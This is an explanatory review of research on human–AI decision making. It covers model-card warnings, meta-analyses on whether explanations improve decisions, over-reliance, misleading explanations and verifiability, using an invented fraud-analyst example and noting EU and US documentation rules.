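The comparison with people working alone may overstate the benefit of the warnings. People with warnings did not have significantly higher overall accuracy in any of the three tasks than people who saw only the AI's answers. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference, so a modest benefit remains possible.

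The evidence is clearest for the two woodpecker species. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse on these birds than people who had no AI. They could tell the two species apart, but deferred to an AI that usually could not. People who saw the warning did about as well as people working alone. On the bird task as a whole, people with warnings did better than either people or the AI alone.

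The warnings did not help people judge hotel reviews with many exclamation marks. The AI was wrong about four in five of these reviews, and each review was either genuine or fake, so people could have been right 80% of the time by reversing its verdict. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. With the satellite images, the warnings had little room to improve accuracy, because people working alone were already about 90% accurate and noticed the AI's mistakes without help.

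Some arithmetic shows when a warning is worth having. Suppose 20 of the 100 orders come from old accounts and are going to new addresses, as the laptop is. The AI is right on 8 of these 20 and on 72 of the other 80. Analysts working alone would be right on 14 of the 20. If they accept the AI's advice on the 80 and use their own judgement on the 20, they get 72 + 14 = 86 right, compared with 80 for the AI alone. In general, compared with always following the AI:

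gain = number of cases with warnings × (person's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

The warning would not help if the analysts were right on only 8 of the 20, or if they already overrode the AI on these orders. A specific warning helps when people can do better than the AI on the cases it covers but would otherwise defer to it.

Cabrera and colleagues also showed each warning on screen beside the case it applied to. The same warning may well help less in a model card's limitations section, because operators have to open the document, remember the warning and recognise that it applies to the current case.

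### Recent experiments on decisions

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone, and the others had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some of those with help saw only the AI's predictions. Others also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy on similar people.

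Behzad and colleagues report that participants were more accurate when given any information about the AI's performance than when given none. Confidence figures and the AI's accuracy on similar people both helped participants judge when to trust a prediction, and accuracy on similar people appeared to help slightly more. The test was fairly demanding, because for half of the AI's mistakes the information wrongly suggested that the prediction was reliable. But participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which few operators do.

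*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) gives two measures for choosing which failures to teach. Coverage is the share of all the model's mistakes that fit a given description. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right answers among the cases that fit it. In the fraud example, the AI gets 12 orders from old accounts to new addresses wrong and 8 right. It makes 20 mistakes in total, so coverage is 60% and the error ratio is 12/8, or 1.5. A description such as "difficult orders" might cover every mistake but have a low error ratio, because the AI also gets many difficult orders right.

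An earlier team taught people the failure patterns of two models, which improved accuracy on an image task but not on exam questions that a language model helped to answer. Stringham and colleagues found that the language model did have failure patterns worth teaching, but that the earlier team's automatic method did not reliably find them. In their own user study, teaching the patterns made people better at predicting when the model would fail but did not make people and model together more accurate.

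A person may recognise that the model is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. Predicting the model's mistakes is only a proxy for deciding well, but it could be more valuable in jobs that offer an option besides accepting or overriding the model's answer. For example, a fraud analyst who doubts both the AI's judgement and their own can escalate the order.

Better models may be harder to describe in this way. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types of problem that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo got wrong at least a third of the time. These accounted for 37.6% of its mistakes. The stronger GPT-4o had one such type, which accounted for 11.2% of its mistakes. Both models are now old, and two models on one set of problems cannot establish a trend. But if a stronger model's remaining mistakes have little in common, a short list of warnings won't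 cover most of them.

### From the model card to the analyst's screen

These results suggest that the fraud team could keep the full card for developers and auditors and rewrite a few entries for the people who review orders. The figures in the right-hand column are invented.

| Entry in the model card | Version for the analyst |
|---|---|
| "Ranks transactions by risk of fraud" | "A high score is a reason to look more closely. Most orders you review are genuine." |
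| "ROC-AUC 0.885" | "Last quarter, 4 in 10 orders in your queue were fraudulent." |
| "May perform poorly on unusual purchases" | "Old account, new address: the AI was wrong on 12 of the last 20. Check for past gifts, and escalate if you are still unsure." |

The last entry should appear only on orders that match it. Cabrera and colleagues recommend descriptions that are actionable, simple and limited to common or serious failures, because people who see constant alerts start to ignore them. Unlike the hotel-review warnings, the entry also includes an instruction.

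The figures have to come from orders that analysts review. The AI's accuracy on all transactions would be misleading, since most are easy enough for the system to approve automatically. Someone also has to recalculate the figures whenever the model changes, because an update can remove an old weakness and introduce a new one. An outdated warning would lead analysts to distrust advice that had become reliable.

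### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets documentation rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so the merchant's model would probably fall outside these rules.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use to the organisation that deploys it. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people. They must also help the organisation interpret the output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on that output,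 and disregard or override it.

A provider could meet the documentation duty with a long manual that no operator opens, but would find it harder to meet the duty to enable oversight that way. Neither article requires an experiment showing that operators make better decisions. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations can find the date that applies to them in the current text of the Act.

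In the United States, the federal health-IT office's HTI-1 rule required certified health-record software, from January 2025, to give users access to "source attributes" for the predictive tools that the software's developer supplies. Like a model card, these attributes cover a tool's purpose, inputs, uses to avoid, measured performance, and maintenance plans. In December 2025 the office proposed removing the requirement in a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, which it said would reduce the burden on developers. Whether or not the requirement remains in force, a hospital can ask for the same information in its purchase contract, along with the tool's error rates on the kinds of patient its own doctors see.

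## Deciding whether to add explanations to the AI's advice

Suppose a fraud team already shows its analysts an AI system's score and recommendation, and is considering adding a panel that lists the six inputs that contributed most to each score. In experiments so far, adding explanations like these has improved decisions very little on average, and far less than the AI's advice itself did.

The best current estimate comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis that pools results from 27 articles and gives more weight to the more precise studies. Participants had to make a decision with a right answer, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan or whether a mushroom was edible, and each participant had to see only one version of the advice. Haag excluded proxy tasks and experiments that showed explanations only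 after the decision.

| Comparison | Participants | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval | Chance that a person with explained AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | About 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64% |
| Explained AI against AI-only | About 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 52.5% |

The standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The last column translates it into a contest between one randomly chosen member of each group. If scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and *d* is the standardised mean difference, then

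chance of doing better = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. A worthless explanation would give 50%.

If analysts' individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations means about five more correct decisions per 100 orders, and a difference of 0.09 means about one more. Subtracting one figure from the other gives only a rough estimate of what the advice contributes, because the two comparisons draw on different sets of experiments, but the advice clearly accounts for most of the improvement.

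### Study quality and type of explanation

Even the small benefit of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials. The most common problem was that researchers had not described how they assigned people to groups or checked that the groups were similar at the start. Some had also excluded participants after assigning them.

In studies with a low risk of bias, explanations improved on AI-only advice by 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The improvement was 0.11 in studies with some concerns about bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk of bias. When Haag removed the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (interval −0.01 to 0.15).

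In the comparison with unaided people, by contrast, the low-risk studies found a larger benefit (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37), although the gap could be due to chance. Weak study design therefore cannot explain why people do better with AI advice, but it may explain part of the apparent benefit of explanations.

Haag also compared three types of explanation, each against AI-only advice.

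| Type | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between the three types of explanation are well within the range of chance, and the intervals overlap heavily, so these results don't give the fraud team a reason to choose feature attribution over the others. Its result is the only one that is significant by itself because its estimate is more precise. The counterfactual group also includes "anchors", which are close to the opposite of counterfactuals because they are rules that state which inputs are enough to fix the AI's output whatever the other inputs are.

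Haag interprets the results to mean that an explanation has to suit the task, so no type is best everywhere. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure how well each explanation suited its task. It also covers only these three types, so it is a weak guide to the written explanations that language models now produce.

### What an average near zero can hide

An average effect close to zero could mean that explanations do almost nothing anywhere, or that they help in some workplaces and do harm in others. In the second case, the average is of little use to any particular organisation.

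In an earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence...*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) reviewed only nine articles. They found a benefit of 0.59 for AI advice with explanations over no AI, and 0.07 over AI advice without explanations. The second figure, based on 11 comparisons, was not significant (interval −0.15 to 0.30).

That interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect. Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall, and it ran from −0.59 to 0.74. At the lower end, a person with explanations would do better than a person without them 34% of the time, and at the upper end, 70% of the time. An organisation that adds explanations could therefore see a substantial gain or loss, even though the average effect is close to zero.

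The range calls for caution because its best result comes from a small sample. That result came from a task about choosing insulin doses for diabetes, in which people who saw similar cases scored 73% and those given only the AI's advice scored 65%. The analysis counted 15 people in the first group and 8 in the second.

Haag's larger collection is more consistent. About half of the variation among its 68 comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations was beyond what chance would produce, and five unusual results caused most of that excess. Without them, the share beyond chance fell to 15% and the average effect was 0.10. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, and the five may include settings where explanations really helped or harmed. But the typical experiment in this collection found a small effect.

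Gains and losses in accuracy can also cancel out within a single workplace. Suppose an explanation makes analysts 3 percentage points more accurate on orders where the AI's advice is right and 12 points less accurate on orders where it is wrong. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 orders, the analysts gain 80 × 0.03 = 2.4 right decisions and lose 20 × 0.12 = 2.4.

Whether the explanation helps overall depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI were right on 95 orders, the same explanation would lead to about 2 more right decisions. If it were right on only 60, there would be 3 fewer. A benefit that a team found in testing could therefore disappear if fraudsters changed their methods and the AI became less accurate.

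### A model that people understood but did not correct

The pooled results would have surprised many researchers a decade ago, who thought it obvious that people who could see how a model worked would notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the formula behind the predictions, which used either two facts about the apartment or eight. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The formula was the model itself, so the explanation could not misrepresent it.

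In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a model that used two facts, with its formula shown, were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a model that used eight facts, with its formula hidden. Following the model more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments its predictions were more accurate than people's final estimates.

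The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price far too high. People who could see the formula had the information needed to find the mistake, but their estimates stayed closer to this price than those of people who could not see it.

A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula were no longer worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led people to correct the model more, and when they saw it, the formula no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula had overloaded people with numbers and distracted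 them from the apartment.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula also made larger errors on ordinary apartments than the other groups that had help from a model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues do not conclude that organisations should hide their models. Seeing the formula did not help people estimate prices, but it helped the researchers predict where the model would fail. They chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue bathrooms. A developer on the fraud team could likewise use the model's weights to decide which kinds of order need a warning.

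### Explanations from an AI no better than the person

Bansal and colleagues found that in earlier experiments, people working with an AI had not been more accurate than the AI alone. The AI in those experiments was more accurate than the participants. Bansal and colleagues then ran their own experiments, using cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test.

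Their comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, a percentage showing how likely the recommendation was to be right. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation. For the law school questions, it was an argument of up to two sentences that one of the researchers had written or adapted from a test-preparation book. The law school figures in this table are the ones Schemmer and colleagues used in their meta-analysis.

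| Task | People alone | AI alone | Recommendation and confidence | With an explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| Law school questions | 58% | 65% | 69.5% | 68.5% |

People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, so this was complementary performance. The same happened with the book reviews. Adding explanations did not increase this advantage. On the two tasks in the table, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, which is the cancelling effect described above.

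The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could easily see these mistakes without help, and suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make them.

They also tried a more cautious design, which explained only the recommended answer when the AI's confidence was high, but also highlighted the evidence for the alternative when it was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

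Every group with AI help saw the confidence figure, so this experiment could not measure the effect of showing it and does not prove that the fraud team should display confidence instead. In a direct comparison from Schemmer and colleagues' data, people identifying dog breeds from photographs were right 80.1% of the time when they saw the AI's confidence and 79.9% when they did not.

### Decisions based on lists of facts

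*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) reported an experiment with 300 people. Its two tasks resemble fraud review more closely, because each case was a short list of facts. Half the participants predicted whether someone had a high income, and half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Each person worked without AI advice, with advice but no explanation, or with advice and an explanation in the form of an anchor rule. Everyone did 10 practice cases and 50 real ones, and learned after each decision whether it was right.

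| Task | People alone | AI-only | With an explanation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 70% | 73% | 84% |
| Reoffending | 64% | 64% | 60% | 69% |

On the income task, people given advice with explanations did significantly better than people working alone. The advice alone accounts for six of the nine points they gained, and the remaining three could easily be due to chance. On the reoffending task, no group differed significantly from any other.

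The anchor-rule explanations did not measurably improve people's ability to recognise bad advice either. Participants had some of this ability, since they followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Few people did better than the AI. On the reoffending task, 10 of the 50 people given only the AI's advice did, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw explanations. People who saw explanations did not take measurably longer over each decision, which may mean that many of them barely read the rules.

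Alufaisan and colleagues had planned for an experiment that could detect a medium-sized effect. An approximate formula gives the number of people needed in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised mean difference of *d*:

people per group ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

This gives 63 people for a difference of 0.5 and more than 1,900 for Haag's average of 0.09. Most individual experiments are far too small to detect an effect as small as Haag's average, so a series of non-significant results suggests that large benefits are uncommon but does not show that explanations are worthless.

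### Whether the person or the AI is better alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

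Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results. This is weaker evidence about the effect of explanations than Haag's, because it mostly compares experiments that included explanations with other experiments that did not. Those experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more than whether the AI explained its advice. The combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

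Cabrera and colleagues ran an experiment on warning people about an AI's weak points. The AI was right 73% of the time on both hotel reviews and birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI achieved by itself. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

An organisation can measure how accurate its AI and its staff each are before it designs any explanations. In the invented fraud example, the AI is right on 80% of the orders and the analysts on 70%. When the AI is more accurate than the people, the two together usually do worse than the AI alone, and these results give no reason to expect an explanation panel to change that. The team might do better to find the kinds of order on which analysts are more accurate than the AI, and let the AI decide more of the rest.

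### The case for explanations

Explanations have improved decisions in some experiments. Several of those that Haag summarises involve recognising things in pictures. Humer and colleagues asked people to decide whether mushrooms were edible, and participants did better with explanations than with the AI's advice alone. Photographs of similar mushrooms helped most. Leichtmann and colleagues found that people, both online and at an arts festival, made better decisions about mushrooms when the app marked the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Chiaburu and colleagues found that example images helped people identify wild bees but also made them more inclined to trust the AI blindly. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which used photographs of meals, belongs in the same group.

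Results from tasks based on lists of facts are less encouraging. Jakubik and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly help people judge loans, and Bauer and colleagues found that explanations sometimes made such decisions worse. Alufaisan and colleagues had already suggested that explanations may work only where the data are highly intuitive. A person can see whether two photographs of mushrooms match, but cannot check in the same way whether −35 is the right weight for an account's age.

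This pattern appears in the results, but nobody has yet established it as a rule. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations sometimes reduced accuracy when people classified animals and objects in photographs. But Goyal and colleagues found that explanations generally improved decisions about loans, while also drawing people closer to the model's biases.

The averages may also underestimate what a well-made explanation can do, because they include early methods that often produced confusing ones. But in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, highlights and arguments that a person had chosen or written did not significantly improve accuracy either. A skilful writer can make a wrong answer sound convincing, so better writing may increase the harm when the AI is wrong, unless the explanation also makes the mistake easier to see.

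The most detailed criticism concerns the experiments themselves. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues used. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' decisions were right. Operators who use a system for months have much more opportunity to learn when its advice and explanations are reliable.

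Only 10 of the 74 papers included groups that received feedback on their decisions. Berger and colleagues compared these with the rest, again measuring the person and the AI together against whichever did better alone.

| Groups that saw explanations | Number of results | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

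Feedback did not appear to matter for groups that received no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations may help mainly when people can learn from the results whether to believe them.

The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is still limited. None of the experiments randomly assigned who received feedback, so something else about the 10 papers could explain the difference. The measure also does not isolate the effect of the explanations. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants received feedback after every case and did better than either people or the AI alone, but they did equally well without the explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues also gave feedback after every decision and found no significant benefit from explanations. Feedback by itself is therefore not enough to make explanations useful, at least over 50 cases.

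Berger and colleagues add that people learn poorly from feedback that is late or unreliable. Fraud analysts get their feedback late and may never learn whether an order they declined was genuine.

The experiments are artificial in other ways too. Many participants were online workers with no experience of the task and little to lose from a mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the arrangements researchers choose to study may not represent those in real workplaces. Professionals might use explanations better because they know enough to spot a bad one, but Haag includes little evidence on this, and it is inconclusive. Gombolay and colleagues tested several types of explanation on diagnostic questions in neurology, with members of the public in one study and people with medical backgrounds in another. The explanations did not consistently improve accuracy, and more experienced participants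 appeared to do worse.

### What the fraud team could do

On this evidence, the fraud team should test the explanation panel against the existing screen before adopting it. An order is a list of facts, and explanations have a poor record on that kind of data. In Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis, AI advice and explanations together gave people no measurable advantage over working alone on such data (0.01), compared with an advantage of 0.72 on text. However, seven of the eight results for lists of facts came from predictions about criminal defendants, which are hard for both people and AI, and fraud may be easier to predict.

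A team of 30 analysts could not detect an effect of 0.09 by giving the panel to half of them. The team could learn more by having every analyst review some orders with the panel and some without, in a random sequence, and comparing each analyst's results under the two conditions. However, analysts may apply what they learn from the panel to the other orders, which would make the panel look less useful than it is.

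The team should also include enough orders that the AI gets wrong, because those are where a persuasive panel could do the most damage. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a test of 500 orders will contain only about 100 such orders.

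## Getting operators to read and test explanations

If the fraud team's test shows no benefit from the explanation panel, analysts may be ignoring it or believing it too readily. The team needs to know which, because a larger, clearer panel would help analysts who overlook it but could mislead those who already trust it too much.

### Explanations that people barely look at

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found that participants often barely read them. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, credits, family background and debts. They gave a first answer, saw the suggestion of an AI that was right 73% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how much each input had influenced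 the suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting in the table, a bar chart or a written text. The analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 students.

The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants shown it, 87% did not follow it, although they had all passed an ordinary attention check. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. But participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of all cases, and they took about half as long to give their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

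Skipping the explanation when the analyst and the AI agree saves time, but it leaves their shared mistakes undetected. In the earlier example of 100 orders, both get the same 8 wrong, and the analyst is least likely to read the panel for those orders.

Participants were right 65.5% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3% after, which is about what they would have scored by always following the AI. Final answers that took under two seconds were right more often (75.1%) than those that took over 20 seconds (66.8%). The quick answers probably came from easier cases, so this does not prove that reading the explanations was useless.

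Longer formats held people's attention. People took 4.0 times as long to give their final answer with a written explanation as with no explanation, and 3.2 times as long with a bar chart. When the AI disagreed with them, their odds of switching to its answer were also higher, by a factor of 6.5 with the text (plausible range 2 to 22) and 4.9 with the bar chart. Highlighting made no significant difference.

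The extra switching was not always an improvement. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw the text switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and 73.3% of cases where it was wrong. Among people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Spillner and colleagues found these patterns by exploring data they had collected for another purpose. The text and bar charts also came from a later round with a rebuilt AI, so the format may not account for the whole difference. Even so, an organisation should not take longer reading times as a sign that an explanation is working.

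### Explanations that change reliance without improving it

People may also read an explanation and draw the wrong conclusion about the advice. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* reports an experiment at the University of Texas at Austin, led by Maria De-Arteaga. An AI predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override its predictions. The explanations highlighted words relevant to the job for some participants and words related to gender for others.

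Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words related to gender. These overrides were no more accurate than the others, and neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than no explanation. A highlighted "she" is a good reason to suspect the model, but it doesn't help people work out whether this particular person is a teacher. Participants who saw job-related words highlighted often assumed that the AI was free of gender bias, but it could still be biased because other words in a biography can carry information about gender.

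An experiment on parole decisions had a slightly better result. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations addressing fairness directly had a small positive effect on decisions. The researchers had balanced the AI's advice and the explanations so that participants could gain nothing by following the explanations alone. The explanations did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice uncritically. The researchers warn that participants' decisions may shift towards whichever definition of fairness the designers chose, so the benefit depends on whether that definition is a good one.

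Doctors have had similar difficulty recognising a biased AI. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Seeing systematically biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore it.

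Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why people accept bad advice that comes with an explanation. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw SHAP explanations with the AI's advice. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of the data to make it wrong half the time. Participants received no feedback, and afterwards they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how far they held it responsible for the result.

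On average, each participant switched once from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one and corrected only 0.6 mistakes of their own, so changing their answers made them less accurate. Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to examine how perceived transparency was related to these harmful switches. The figures below are standardised, so a value of 0.2 means a rise of one standard deviation in perceived transparency goes with a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in harmful switches.

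| Route from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Strength |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

On this account, people who feel they understand the AI are better at resisting its mistakes, but they also trust it more and feel less responsible for the outcome, and these effects outweigh the benefit. Perceived transparency had almost the same total relationship with helpful switches (0.174) as with harmful ones. People who found the AI transparent followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

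The experiment is weaker evidence about explanations. The researchers randomly assigned explanations, but they only measured feelings of transparency, trust and responsibility, and did so after all 12 decisions. People who had already followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify doing so. Seeing explanations raised perceived transparency by only 0.192, and its correlation with harmful switches was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. Matschak and colleagues therefore offer a plausible account of how over-reliance develops, but they have not established that explanations caused it.

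### Wrong explanations of right advice

An AI can give the right answer for a wrong reason, especially if a language model writes the explanation. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 160 people who classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The AI always named the right style, but the wrong explanations pointed to things visible in the photograph that did not support that style. Participants classified 12 buildings with whatever help their group received, then six without any, and finally described each style in their own words.

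| Group | Accuracy during the task | Accuracy afterwards, without AI | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2 |
| AI-only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4 |
| Right explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0 |
| Wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6 |

People who saw wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who saw only the AI's answers. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. Accuracy without the AI was not significantly lower after wrong explanations than after right ones or none. Losing the AI's help also reduced accuracy about as much for people who had seen only its answers as for people who had seen wrong explanations. These results do not establish Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that wrong explanations damaged people's later ability to do the task alone.

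The damage to people's reasoning is still a concern where staff learn on the job. A trainee analyst might read that an order is suspicious because it is going to an office, when the real reason is something else. The trainee would correctly decline the order but might then distrust office addresses in later orders. A manager who looked only at the share of correct decisions would not notice that the trainee had learned the wrong reason.

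Wrong explanations also lowered accuracy during the task, from 92.5% to 86.0%. The advice was always right, so participants made mistakes only when they rejected it. They could open a description of each style while they worked, so some may have checked the explanation, seen that it did not fit, and rejected the advice too. Checking was sensible, but a faulty explanation does not prove that the advice is wrong.

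### Verifying an answer without solving the whole task

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. The benefit is greatest when verifying the answer takes much less work than solving the task from scratch.

Suppose someone has to decide whether 8,633 is prime. By hand, they would divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would find a factor only at the 24th prime, 89. If an AI answers "not prime" and adds "89 × 97", the person can check the answer with one multiplication, without trusting the AI or knowing how it found the factors. A feature attribution for the same answer might show that the number's size and last digit had the most influence. Even if that described the model perfectly, the person would still have to search for a factor to check the answer.

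Fok and Weld use the example of a maze. The AI states whether a route leads from the entrance to the exit and, if one does, highlights it. Without the highlighting, people can only trust the answer blindly or solve the maze themselves. With it, they can trace the route in seconds and save their effort for the mazes where the AI has made a mistake. The person and the AI together can then do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which nobody knows a fast way to find a solution but anyone can check one quickly.

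Such a check may be able to show that the advice is right but not that it is wrong. If the highlighted route runs into a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may have another route. Similarly, a number isn't necessarily prime because the proposed factors give the wrong product. An operator who finds a faulty explanation should therefore work through the case rather than reverse the advice.

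Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 experimental results. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and they did not achieve complementary performance, which means doing better with the AI's help than either people or the AI alone. In five, which involved mazes or questions with factual or multiple-choice answers, the explanation allowed verification and people achieved complementary performance. In the other three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, people achieved complementary performance without being able to verify the answer, but they also did so when shown only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

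This pattern is less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. The successful experiments also used different tasks from most of the others. A person can trace a maze or find a fact in a trusted text, but cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend, so the task may matter more than the explanation. Fok and Weld accept that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

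Their 21 unsuccessful results include the fraud-detection experiment by Jesus and colleagues. An analyst can check some of what a panel displays, but the check may not show whether the order is fraudulent, as these invented entries illustrate.

| Entry in the panel | What the analyst can confirm | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "Addresses do not match: +45" | The addresses differ | Whether the difference matters for this order |
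| "Four of five similar orders were genuine" | The past orders and their outcomes | Whether this order is similar in the ways that matter |
| "Customer sent two earlier gifts to this address, neither disputed" | Both gifts, in the account history | Whether someone has taken over the account |

The record of earlier gifts comes closest to a route through the maze, because it is evidence about the order itself.

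### Useful signals that nobody can verify

Guo and colleagues reject the claim that an explanation must be verifiable to help. They argue that a signal can contain little or no information about the case and still lead people to make better use of what they already know. One example is a figure for the AI's overall accuracy, which is the same for every case. A low figure may prompt an analyst to give more weight to information the model lacks, such as a phone call with the customer.

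The woodpecker warning that Cabrera and colleagues tested supports this objection. Participants could not verify it, but it still helped them because they could recognise the birds themselves.

Fok and Weld could fairly reply that a warning about reliability is not an explanation of the AI's answer, but the distinction makes little difference to an organisation deciding what to put on the screen. A verifiable explanation can help even an operator who could not have solved the case alone, whereas a warning gives that operator only a reason to escalate it.

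### Whether checking is worth the effort

An explanation that people can check does not help if they don't check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat checking as a choice. A person can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. Accepting takes no effort, so people will check only if checking is easy enough or a correct answer matters enough to them.

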